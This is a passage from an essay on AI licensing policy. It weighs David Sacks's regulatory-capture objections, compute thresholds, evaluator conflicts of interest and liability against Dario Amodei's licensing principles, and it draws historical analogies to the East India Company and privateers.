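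Mowshowitz has the same concern about Amodei's plan. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says a company could satisfy a reporting law without meaning it, and that Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and another for its own purposes. He also says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

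### Whether licensing would be regulatory capture

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs his council of science advisers, is the best-known opponent of Amodei's plan. He has called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He means that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He thinks that approvals could take years, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and that China would win as a result.

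In September, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace, Sacks told them to "go ahead". His post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), argued that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. According to Diario TI, OpenAI answers that a laboratory slowing down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. The duopoly claim also weakens Sacks's warning about China. If the two companies lead by as much as he suggests, they would probably keep their lead during a wait of 60 to 90 days, though they might lose it in a queue of several years.

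Sacks has a better argument about who would need a licence. In October he objected that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", because it covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). According to Hot Air, today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Startups could therefore exceed the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic's June framework had a second test, which exempted companies with $500 million or less in AI revenue unless they spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Congress could answer most of this objection by keeping that test and raising the computing threshold.

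The evaluators' independence is harder to fix. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that foundation now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. These ties do not show that any assessment was dishonest, but the law could prevent them. In 1812 the guarantors of a privateer's bond were not allowed to have an interest in the ship. Congress could similarly bar evaluators with financial or family ties to a developer, and have an agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on the industry.

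The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, objects to licensing more generally. Its analyst Adam Thierer argued in 2023 that making developers seek permission would slow useful products and favor established companies, and that courts and existing agencies could deal with actual harms. Liability after the fact works for many products, but it works less well for an accident too large for the company to pay for, or for a model that a foreign government steals. Amodei would keep both licensing and liability, so a company that followed the licensing rules could still be sued.

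Other critics think the plan is too weak. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. He says it would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent, catastrophic danger. Westover and Sheffield warn that companies might keep acting dangerously with "a stamp of approval".

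Both groups of critics describe capture, but one objects to rules that burden competitors and the other to rules that do not restrain the company that wrote them. A lobbyist's draft is better evidence of what a company will accept than an essay by its chief executive, so Bullock's criticism is more serious if his account is right. Congress could test his criticism by writing a bill with all five of Amodei's principles and seeing whether Anthropic supported it.

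Sacks also fears political abuse. After the midterms he predicted that Democrats would use model approvals to build a "surveillance and censorship state". An agency could delay a model because officials disliked its answers. Limiting the agency to a narrow list of dangers, requiring written reasons for its decisions and allowing appeals to a court would reduce this risk. The Commerce Department's order in June had few such safeguards, yet Sacks defended it on the administration's behalf the next day.

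### Combining the options

Prohibition and licensing overlap more than their supporters suggest. Amodei's fifth principle would ban the training of certain models until their developers had adequate safeguards, and the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end once federal rules were in place. Apart from the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence, the main difference is that advanced development would stop under the bill if officials did nothing, whereas under Amodei's proposal it would continue until an agency blocked it.

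Licensing can also lead to absorption, as it did when Parliament went from reading the East India Company's letters to taking over its army. A similar path for AI might begin with compulsory reports and testing, continue with evaluators inside the company and government approval of each training run, and end with a government takeover after a disaster. Each step would give officials more of the knowledge needed to run a laboratory.

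Strict licensing could also make the takeover cheaper. If it cut Anthropic's value by half, the price would fall from $1.5 trillion to $750 billion. The owners would probably argue that the government had used the rules to avoid paying full price, and a court might agree if officials had planned this. Investors who expected this would put less money into safety and security beforehand, which was Hicks Beach's reason for paying the Niger company.

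The government could instead license civilian models and keep its own copies for military use. This would leave commercial development in private hands, but the company's staff would know how to build the military's models. The state would still depend on them for the next version, much as governments that licensed privateers depended on merchants for ships.

Fist and colleagues would start with measures that are useful even if the worst risks never appear, such as giving officials a clearer view of automated AI research and the expertise to understand it. They would also set danger thresholds in advance. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing models. This order makes sense because an agency must be able to evaluate a model before it can competently license it, let alone own it.

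They also want to avoid creating a regulator that a later government could easily misuse. That is difficult when the executive has already taken two models offline with about ninety minutes' notice. If a licensing law left this power untouched, companies would get a fair hearing before the new agency, but the president could still bypass the agency. Congress would therefore have to limit emergency orders in the same statute.
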